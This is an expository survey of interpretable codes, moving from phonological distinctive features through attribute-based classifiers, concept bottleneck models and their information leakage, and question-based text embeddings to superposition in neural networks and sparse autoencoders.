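A *phoneme* is a sound that can distinguish one word from another, as /b/ and /p/ distinguish "bat" from "pat". A *distinctive feature* is a property, usually yes/no, that separates some of a language's phonemes from others. *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (Jakobson, Fant and Halle, 1952) described sounds by oppositions such as nasal versus oral and tense versus lax. *The Sound Pattern of English* (Chomsky and Halle, 1968) used features to write rules for how words are pronounced.

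Four features can distinguish nine English consonants:

| Consonant | Voiced | Nasal | Lips | Tongue tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /p/ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| /b/ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| /m/ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| /t/ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| /d/ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| /n/ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| /k/ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /g/ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /ŋ/ (as in "sing") | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The vocal cords vibrate during voiced sounds, and air flows through the nose during nasal sounds. The last two columns show where the mouth closes. The bottom three consonants have a 0 in both because the speaker makes them with the back of the tongue. Distinguishing nine consonants takes at least four bits, so a dense code with arbitrary patterns would be no shorter.

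The names make rules short. The English plural ending is /s/ in "caps", "cats" and "racks", but /z/ in "cabs", "beds", "bags", "rooms", "pens" and "songs". As a list of phonemes, the rule is "/s/ after /p/, /t/ or /k/, and /z/ after /b/, /d/, /g/, /m/, /n/ or /ŋ/". In features, it is "the ending has the same voicing as the sound before it". The list needs more phonemes to cover "cuffs", "caves" and "bees", but the feature rule already covers them. (Words that end in a hissing sound, such as "bus", need another rule.) The feature rule also works for foreign sounds. English speakers who pronounce "Bach" with its voiceless German final consonant use /s/ in the plural.

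Linguists call a group of phonemes that share certain feature values a *natural class*. The nine consonants form 511 non-empty groups, 36 of which are natural classes under the four features. If we shuffled the patterns among the consonants, 36 groups would still have short descriptions, but the rules of English would refer to few of them.

### Eleven questions for Russian

Cherry, Halle and Jakobson (1953), in *Toward the Logical Description of Languages in Their Phonemic Aspect*, compared the number of features used to distinguish Russian phonemes with the minimum number of bits needed. They treated each feature as a yes/no question about a phoneme, such as whether it is nasal or voiced. They counted 42 phonemes and needed a list of eleven questions to identify any of them. An arbitrary code would need only six bits, since log₂ 42 is about 5.4.

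Part of the extra length comes from questions that divide the phonemes unevenly. Only 12 of the 42 are "vocalic", for example, so that answer conveys 0.86 bits instead of one. A bigger part comes from questions that become irrelevant once others are answered. It takes nine of the eleven answers to identify /t/ but only five to identify a stressed /o/.

Cherry and colleagues let the earlier answers determine which question comes next and skipped unnecessary questions, which reduced the average number of questions per phoneme from 11 to 6.5. When they also weighted the phonemes by how often they occurred in a transcript of ten thousand sounds of Russian conversation, the average was 5.79 questions, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4.78 bits. Meaningful questions therefore require about one more answer per phoneme than the minimum. The shorter code is a little harder to read because the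 fourth digit records the answers to different questions for vowels and consonants, but every digit still records the answer to a named question.

They granted that someone might invent a set of features that needs only 5.4 questions. They kept their own set because its features are closely related to how people produce speech. The redundancy also helps listeners in noisy conditions.

Languages seem to favour sound systems that such codes describe compactly. Clements (2003), in *Feature economy in sound systems*, used a balanced sample of the world's languages to test the principle that languages tend to maximize the number of sounds per feature. For example, /p/, /t/ and /k/ need two features, which is 1.5 sounds per feature. Adding voicing makes /b/, /d/ and /g/ available and raises the ratio to 2, and adding nasality raises it to 2.25. *Consonant co-occurrence classes and the feature-economy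 principle* traces the idea back to early structuralist linguistics.

Other pressures keep languages from using every combination. *The role of features in speech sound inventories* reports, based on the phoneme sets of 451 languages, that languages tend to avoid certain feature values. The combination of voiceless and nasal, for example, is missing from the table of English consonants.

Linguists disagree about whether features are universal. *The Sound Pattern of English* assumes a universal set, but speakers might instead learn the features of their own language from its sound patterns. *The Motivation for Contrastive Feature Hierarchies in Phonology* gives priority to the features that play a role in a language's sound patterns, even if the resulting set is uneconomical or differs between languages. Clements's *Representational economy in constraint-based phonology* takes a middle position.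 It assumes a universal set, but argues that a language uses only the features it needs to express its patterns, and that speakers discover these through experience.

If features are language-particular, a linguist who can read the code for Russian can't assume that the same features will work for another language. Linguists would first have to find each language's features, much as researchers do when they study a trained network. Once they had found them, that language's code would be no less readable.

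### Attributes of animals

*Attribute-based classification* describes image classes in the same way. Animals with Attributes, a collection that Lampert and colleagues introduced in 2009, describes 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as having stripes or hooves. A classifier predicts the attributes of an image and then chooses the animal whose attributes best match the predictions.

Six bits would be enough to tell the 50 animals apart, and a local code would need only 50 units. The longer attribute code can also include animals that have no training pictures. Predictors for stripes and hooves can be trained on pictures of tigers and horses, and a zebra can then be recognized from its list of attributes. An arbitrary six-bit codeword for "zebra" would not work, because training on other animals would not teach the predictors to produce it.

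| Items | Named units | Minimum bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 English consonants | 4 | 4 |
| 42 Russian phonemes | 11 | 6 |
| 50 animals | 85 | 6 |
| 200 bird species | 112 | 8 |

The animal code is long because its attributes overlap. For example, an animal with flippers almost always swims, so recording that it swims adds little information. The 50 animals use almost none of the 2^85 possible combinations of attributes, whereas the nine consonants use more than half of their sixteen patterns. A code with named bits can be short only if the items use most of the combinations that the names allow.

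### Concept bottleneck models

The example of the 200 bird species comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built named units into a neural network. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the first stage predicts a list of concepts from the input, and the second stage predicts the label from those concepts alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept.

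They tested the idea by identifying the species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour, and by grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. They gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. Each species therefore has a fixed codeword, like the classes in Dietterich and Bakiri's error-correcting codes, except that each column of the code is a named attribute.

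Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. *Independent* training teaches the second stage from the true concepts, and *sequential* training teaches it from the first stage's predictions. *Joint* training adjusts both stages at once to minimize

label error + λ × concept error

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on the concepts.

| Training | Bird species correct | Bird attributes correct | Error in x-ray grades |
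| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% (probes) | 0.441 |

The x-ray figures are typical errors on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds and did not increase the error on the x-rays. It also made the concepts easier to read. The bottleneck network got about four attributes wrong per photograph, an accuracy of 96.6 percent, while linear probes on the ordinary network got about ten wrong.

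In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The joint model identified 51.8 percent of the birds, compared with 37.3 percent for the ordinary network. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images with that attribute have many different backgrounds, and the attribute's predictor is less likely to rely on any one of them.

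### Correcting a wrong concept

In a bottleneck model, the input can affect the label only through the concept units. If the model predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees only a flaw in the image, the radiologist can change that concept, and the second stage then computes a new grade. This is called an *intervention*. A linear probe can find a direction for "bone spur" in an ordinary network, but the user still doesn't know how to change that concept alone.

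Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in x-ray grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who can see the wing colour would name it once rather than answer a question about each colour. Accuracy didn't improve much until they had made several such corrections, partly because they chose the attributes in random order. These results are optimistic, because real experts sometimes get a concept wrong.

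Independent models gained the most from corrections, because their second stage had learned from true concepts. But one joint x-ray model, trained with a very small λ, got slightly worse when it received the true value of every concept. Its second stage relied on information in the concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

### How information leaks through named units

The extra information in the concept scores is called *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

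Leakage is possible because the units usually hold *soft* scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives high-grade tumours a score of 0.9 if the image shows signs that the cancer has spread and 0.7 if it doesn't. Both scores mean "high grade", so the concept is correct either way, but the second stage can use the difference to choose a treatment. A doctor who reads the concepts doesn't see that the score also carries information about spread. If the doctor sets the score to 1, the treatment may change even though the grade hasn't.

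The first stage can also learn a concept from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used methods that show which parts of an input affect each concept, and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The bird labels make this likely because all birds of a species have the same attributes, so a network that recognizes a species by its head can get the wing colour right without using the wings.

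Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their *concepts-task leakage* score for a concept is

max(0, [*I*(score; label) − *I*(true concept; label)] / *H*(label))

where *I* is mutual information and *H*(label) is the uncertainty about the label in bits. Say the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The uncertainty about the label is then 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 of this, because the label is certain if the concept is present and a coin toss if it's absent. A score for that concept that gave away the label completely would remove all 0.81 bits, so the leakage would be (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62. They trained a model on a task of this kind with little emphasis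 on the concepts, and the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than the concept itself.

A second measure, *interconcept leakage*, is the extra information that the scores for different concepts contain about one another. For example, the scores for wing colour might reveal more about beak shape than the true wing colour does.

Neither concept accuracy nor label accuracy reveals leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate:

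| Model | Concepts correct | Labels correct | Loss when given the true concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical data, scores from 0 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Numerical data, unlimited scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| 3-D shapes, more emphasis on concepts | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3-D shapes, less emphasis on concepts | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last column shows how much lower each model's label accuracy is than that of a second stage trained on true concepts, when both are given true concepts. The last model gets every concept and every label right, but if a user enters the same concepts as exact 0s and 1s, it gets only about a third of the labels right.

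This loss tended to be larger in models with higher concepts-task leakage. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 on each of eight datasets, including the birds and a collection of skin lesions. Less emphasis on the concepts and unlimited scores both increased leakage. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was too simple for the task.

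### What hard concepts prevent and what they cost

A *hard* model passes only 0s and 1s to the second stage. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in hard models, but they had also trained the two stages independently, which matters as much as the rounding. Rounding limits each unit to one bit, but the 112 bird attributes together could still carry much more than the eight bits needed to identify the species. If the two stages were trained together, training could set some bits to wrong values that help identify the label. When the stages are trained independently, the second learns from the true concepts, so it can't learn to use such errors.

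How much accuracy a model loses by using hard concepts depends on which concepts are missing from its list. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts and trained a second stage on the true values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 83.6 percent on the birds and from 99.9 to 84.0 percent on the skin lesions. A hard model with the same remaining concepts can't be expected to do better, even if it predicts all of them correctly.

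*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy above this limit, which is the best possible with the true concepts. If the limit is 83.6 percent and a model scores 90 percent, its leakage is 6.4 points. This test can't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy, as they are for the 3-D shapes.

Several designs are meant to recover the lost accuracy. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90 percent of the bird attributes barely changed how well such a model identified species, so most of its accuracy can't depend on the concepts. In their own tests, putting more emphasis on the concepts usually increased the leakage between them.

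Another option is a *side channel*, a set of unnamed units next to the named ones. The reader then knows which part of the code has no stated meaning. In principle, the named units no longer need to carry hidden information. However, the second stage may rely mostly on the side channel, and correcting a concept then has little effect.

Other repairs keep the list of concepts but change how the model handles them. *Stochastic* concept bottlenecks, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews, estimate how the concepts vary together, so that correcting one can also update related ones. This gives the model a legitimate way to use relations between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) analyzes leakage using two requirements from information theory. A representation should contain everything about its concept and nothing else, but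 the usual training rewards only the first requirement.

Designers can also ask a language model to suggest more concepts and use a vision-language model to score them, which avoids manual labelling. Parisini and colleagues expect models built this way to leak as much as other sequential models, because the scores may carry extra information from the vision-language model.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

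*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field should stop trying to remove all leakage. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept for scales must either get this information elsewhere or make mistakes. The paper also points out that using language models to generate concepts doesn't fully solve the problem, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

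He calls leakage *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To achieve this, he proposes training the model to predict the right label even when all its concepts are set to their true values. This targets the failure in the 3-D shapes experiment, where giving the model the true concepts ruined its predictions.

But a model can respond well to corrections even if its concepts don't fully explain its answers. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models with more leakage can respond better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but argues that incomplete concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. This defence is weaker than it seems, because although a hard model trained on incomplete concepts makes more mistakes, a user can trace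 each of its labels to the concepts it reports. Benign leakage gives the user better predictions and useful corrections, but not a complete explanation.

Researchers are now building leakage measurements into broader tests. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies both of Parisini and colleagues' scores to models with several kinds of input and examines how the scores relate to concept accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces artificial benchmarks, distinguishes between correcting a predicted concept and editing the input to add or remove the concept. Editing the input is a useful check on the first stage. For example, removing the streaks from a picture of a skin lesion should lower the score for "streaks" and leave unrelated scores unchanged.

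### Embeddings made of yes/no answers

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a passage so that computers can compare passages by meaning. The individual numbers usually have no names. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a language model's answers to yes/no questions about the text. Designing the embedding then means choosing questions instead of adjusting weights. With only a few questions, they predicted people's brain responses to language significantly better than an established interpretable method did.

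Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, automated the choice of questions. They gave a language model examples from one group of similar texts and examples from other groups, and asked for ten questions whose answer was "yes" for every example from the first group and "no" for all the others. They had to tell the model to avoid complex questions, because otherwise it tended to join two conditions to get the right answers instead of finding a deeper difference between the groups. A question that joins conditions like this is not much easier to read than a learned bit that means "birds, trucks or mushrooms". Almost any group can be described if the description is long enough, so a readable code needs short descriptions.

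The resulting codes are very long. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged the questions in levels from general to specific. They repeatedly divided 6.8 million texts into smaller groups and generated questions for each group. This produced 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. Twenty-three bits would be enough to give each text its own arbitrary code, but similar texts wouldn't have similar codes.

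Oda, Chuang and colleagues linked each specific question to a more general one and showed readers the general one instead, to make the answers easier to read. If two specific questions lead to the same general question, the reader has one fewer to check. For many pairs of levels, a "yes" to the specific question implied a "yes" to the general one in more than two-thirds of cases, according to a language-inference model. In the rest, the substitute may be wrong. One example replaces a question about whether a text relates to health or medical conditions with one about whether it discusses "physical or anatomical concepts". The substitute works for an article on blood pressure but might not for one on health insurance.

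More questions improved performance, but the fourth level did only slightly better than the third. With the same number of questions, general ones sometimes worked better than specific ones, because the answer to a specific question is "no" for almost every text and therefore gives little information.

Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text would be slow, so Oda, Chuang and colleagues use one only to label training examples. They then train small predictors to estimate the answers from an ordinary embedding. The named bits are therefore derived from an embedding whose dimensions have no names, much like the results of linear probes, and can't contain any information about the text that the embedding has lost.

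Each predictor gives the probability of a "yes", and the designer sets the threshold above which the bit is on. Performance was best with a threshold of about 0.3, so a bit can be on even when the predictor gives "no" a higher probability. Oda, Chuang and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, a person may answer "no" to questions that the embedding marks "yes". The threshold that works best for comparing texts may therefore make the bits' names less accurate.

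## Why trained networks hold more features than neurons

The designer of a concept bottleneck model assigns a unit to each concept, but in ordinary trained networks, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The best-known explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron has to help represent several. *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces this idea to early work on word embeddings. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the first unambiguous demonstration, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

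### A network that copies its input

The toy network receives *n* numbers, each standing for one feature, and has to reproduce them after passing them through *m* hidden units, where *m* is smaller than *n*. This is like the encoder problem, except that several features can be active at once. It works in four steps:

1. **Input.** Each feature *x*ᵢ is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A high *S* makes the features sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.
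2. **Compression.** The hidden activations are *h* = *Wx*. Each feature has its own column in the table of weights *W*, which is its direction. The network multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results.
3. **Reconstruction.** The output is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with each feature's direction, and *b* (the *bias*) shifts each result up or down. The *ReLU* function then replaces negative numbers with zero.
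4. **Loss.** Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features, where *x*′ᵢ is the output and *I*ᵢ is the feature's importance.

Suppose a network has two hidden units for five features. If all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. If the features are rarely active, it represents all five. When they are equally important and each is active 5 percent of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

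Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If all directions have length 1 and there is no bias, the outputs are:

| Active features (value 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
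| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature comes out almost correctly, because the ReLU removes the negative overlaps. In the last row, however, the largest output belongs to feature 2, which isn't active. Errors like this are tolerable only if they are rare. If each feature is active half the time, 81 percent of inputs have two or more active features, compared with only 2 percent if each is active 5 percent of the time.

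A negative bias can also remove the small positive errors in the first row, but it lowers the correct outputs too. In the pentagon, making the directions 1.2 times as long would offset a bias of −0.45 for a single feature with value 1, so its output would be 1 and every other output would be 0. A single feature with value 0.5 would still have an output of only 0.28.

Without the ReLU, even a single active feature would cause an error of −0.81 in each of two others. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains that a linear version of the network never gains by representing more features than it has hidden units.

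### When sharing a unit pays off

Two features can share one unit if one of them pushes it up and the other pushes it down. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when sharing reduces error. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the network reserves the unit for one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its average squared error is *p*. If the features share the unit, they cancel when both are on and the network misses both, which gives an average squared error of 2*p*². Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. When *p* is 5 percent, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

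This threshold depends on how important each feature is. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, ignoring it gives an expected loss of 0.1*p* and sharing gives 1.1*p*², so sharing is better only if *p* is below about 9 percent. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that trained networks with two features and one unit behave similarly, switching abruptly between ignoring the less important feature, sharing the unit and reserving it for one feature.

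A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the code preserves when two features share a unit. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout explains at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 95 percent when *p* is 5 percent.

Larger toy networks do the same. Over a wide range of sparsity, networks with 400 features and 30 hidden units often arranged features in opposite pairs, which use half a dimension per feature. Pentagons use two-fifths of a dimension per feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* says these neat shapes are probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

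Which features overlap depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that often occur together and opposite directions for features that never do. If real networks do the same, a polysemantic neuron will often combine features from unrelated contexts, which would make it especially hard to name.

These results come from toy networks. The experimenters chose the features and how often each appeared, and the network only had to reproduce the features. In the basic version, the hidden layer has no ReLU, so rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the output, and individual neurons have no special meaning. A second version added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, most neurons in that version represented one feature each when features were common and several when they were rare. *Toy Models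 of Superposition* leaves open how much of this applies to real networks.

### Computing with overlapping codes

A useful network has to compute new features as well as preserve old ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes a way for networks to do this with overlapping codes, called *feature channel coding*. Its main example is AND, which is true when all its inputs are on.

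A neuron can compute the AND of two on/off inputs as

ReLU(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. In feature channel coding, both inputs connect to the same small set of neurons, and every neuron in the set does this calculation. The set is the code for that AND. In one of their examples, inputs 3 and 6 both connect to neurons 4 and 10, so these two neurons turn on together when both inputs are on.

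Codes for different ANDs can share neurons. In the same example, neuron 2 is part of two codes, one for inputs 2 and 4 and one for inputs 7 and 9. If inputs 2 and 7 are on, neuron 2 turns on even though neither AND is true. But the other neurons in both codes stay off, so the next layer can add up the whole code and ignore a partial match. A false activation matters less if each code has more neurons, as long as any two codes share only a few neurons.

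Sharing neurons helps less with computing features than with storing them. If few features are active at once, the number that *m* neurons can store grows exponentially with *m*. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that the limit for computation is much lower. The proof applies to a network design whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of *d* ANDs. Specifying the list takes roughly *d* log *d* bits, but a layer with *m* inputs and *m* neurons has only *m*² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, *d* can therefore grow no faster than *m*²/log *m*. A network built for one particular list may be able to compute more ANDs.

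### Reading the codes from the weights

To find out whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs. The correct output was yes if both inputs in at least one pair were on, which is an OR of eight ANDs.

The table of first-layer weights looked meaningless until the two inputs of each pair were put side by side and only the neurons with a positive weight to the output were kept. The two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights on every remaining neuron, and the neurons where both weights were positive formed the pair's code. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, shared neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

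Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, so it can't be labeled with any one of them. It also responds to inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair. But the codes of those two inputs have only neurons 0 and 4 in common, so this false signal is weaker than the signal from a real pair, whose inputs share a whole code. Neurons with a negative weight to the output cancel much of the false signal.

Sorting the inputs this way requires knowing the formula, but Adler and colleagues could also recover the formula from the weights alone, without running the network on any inputs or training a second network to interpret it. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the task well, this method found nearly all the pairs.

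They found similar codes in several other tasks:

- When an AND required one of its inputs to be off, that input had negative weights on the code's neurons.
- For a plain OR of all the inputs, the average bias was close to zero, compared with −0.61 for the ANDs. This makes sense because a single input is enough to make an OR true.
- For an AND of several ORs, the network learned an equivalent formula. It detected pairs in which both inputs were off and answered no if it found one.
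- In a simple pattern-recognition task, the network had to say whether a string of 128 bits contained four 1s in a row. Each of the possible positions had a code of about 13 neurons on average.

In the last task, Adler and colleagues used the codes to identify the exact positions of the 1s in 83 percent of test strings, although the network had only learned to answer yes or no. On the yes/no question, the codes produced false alarms about 7 percent of the time and misses about 8 percent, compared with 1 and 2 percent for the full network. The codes therefore explain much of what the network does, but they leave out the neurons with negative output weights.

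### When the codes run out of room

Adler and colleagues then made the formulas longer until the networks failed. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas combined 2 to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. A neuron could belong to the code for an AND only if it had positive weights from all of that AND's four inputs and a positive weight to the output.

We can estimate how many code neurons each AND can have. About half of the neurons had a positive weight to the output, and about half of the weights into those neurons were positive, so a network with *j* hidden neurons has about 8*j* positive weights available for codes. Each AND uses four of them on every neuron in its code, so there is room for about 2*j* code entries. Dividing these among *k* ANDs gives each one 2*j*/*k* neurons, if we ignore weights that several ANDs share.

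With as many ANDs as neurons, the estimate is two neurons per AND, and the trained network with 32 of each had almost exactly two. At all three sizes, training errors began to accumulate when the average number of neurons per AND fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. With 64 ANDs and 32 neurons, the estimate is one neuron per AND, about what random signs would produce. The number of ANDs without any code neuron rose along with the errors. More positive weights would have allowed more code entries, but would have made it harder to tell four inputs from one AND apart from four inputs from different ANDs.

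This is good evidence that the networks depend on these codes, although nobody tested it by changing the codes directly. Errors began at about the point where the ANDs started to outnumber the neurons, so the result isn't evidence of superposition. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that networks can handle many more ANDs when each has only two inputs.

Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments that gives a clearer example of computation in superposition. The networks had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features, using only 50 hidden neurons. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the experiment's design had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

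Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network computed all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's main output changed to the second feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were about a fifth too small, but the change shows that the network used these codes. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, depending on how the loss weights large and small errors.

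### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence for language models is less direct. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained linear probes on several Pythia models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. Many of the neurons were polysemantic, but small groups of them could still identify a property cleanly. Overlapping codes would produce this result, but it doesn't show how many features the models represent.

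In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in how language models improve with size. They first trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more frequent than others. When the network represented only the most frequent features, its loss depended on how often the other features occurred. When it represented all of them, most of the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*, as in the noise formula for random patterns. The loss fell at the same rate, halving when the width *m* doubled, unless a few features were much more frequent than the rest.

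They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of weights in the output layer as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*. The toy model predicts that loss is also proportional to 1/*m*, an exponent of 1. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

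The overlaps are weak evidence because a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't give every token a direction at right angles to all the others, and random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The measurement also covers only tokens in the output layer, so we can't infer much from it about whether the hidden layers represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

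The match between the exponents is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues only conjecture that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention a competing theory that predicts the same 1/*m* rule because wider networks average over a larger number of noisy parts, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still unproven, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

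### Why a polysemantic neuron is not proof

Several other kinds of code also produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. In a rotated code, for example, the features' directions are at right angles but don't line up with single neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that these neurons are polysemantic even though the features barely interfere. The ReLU puts some pressure on a network to line features up with neurons, but this pressure may be weak if the features rarely occur together.

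A unit can also respond to several patterns because the code is nonlinear. In *Learning Internal Representations*, a single hidden unit encoded four patterns and responded to several of them. The unit represented each pattern as a different value along one direction, not as a separate direction.

A neuron in a compositional code may seem polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognize the property it represents. Someone who had never heard of voicing might see no connection between the sounds /b/, /n/ and /g/, and conclude that a "voiced" unit represents several unrelated features.

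Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and training could preserve this arrangement. Adler and colleagues' network trained on eight ANDs also used overlapping codes, although it had 16 neurons. They suggest that training is more likely to find such solutions because there are many more of them than solutions with one neuron per AND.

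These explanations call for different remedies. A single rotation is enough to make a rotated code readable, and it loses no information, but no rotation can make a layer with more features than neurons readable, because there are too few axes for each feature to have its own.

Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions instead of by what single neurons respond to. The directions must overlap, and one decoder must be able to recover every feature accurately. To show that a layer has more features than dimensions, researchers would have to recover more features than it has units. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that researchers have already done this by extracting millions of interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions.

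If the model represents all of those features as separate directions, many of the directions must overlap. But the researchers set the number of dictionary entries in their sparse autoencoders in advance, so a large dictionary doesn't by itself show that the model has that many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, and it still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

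## Expanding a dense code into a sparse one

When a layer has more features than axes, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number will stand for one feature.

### How the autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on the much smaller GPT-2 small, which has 768 activations per token at each layer. Their *TopK* design works in four steps:

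1. **Encoder.** The autoencoder subtracts a learned offset from the activations *x* and computes one weighted sum for each entry in its dictionary.
2. **Sparsity rule.** It keeps the *k* largest sums and sets the rest to zero. The average number of active entries per input, called *L0*, is therefore exactly *k*.
3. **Decoder.** Each entry has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies the direction of each active entry by the entry's activation, adds the results, and adds the offset back. This gives the reconstruction *x*′.
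4. **Loss.** Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. It needs no labels.

Older designs keep every positive sum and add a penalty proportional to the total activation. The penalty also produces sparse codes, but it shrinks the activations that remain.

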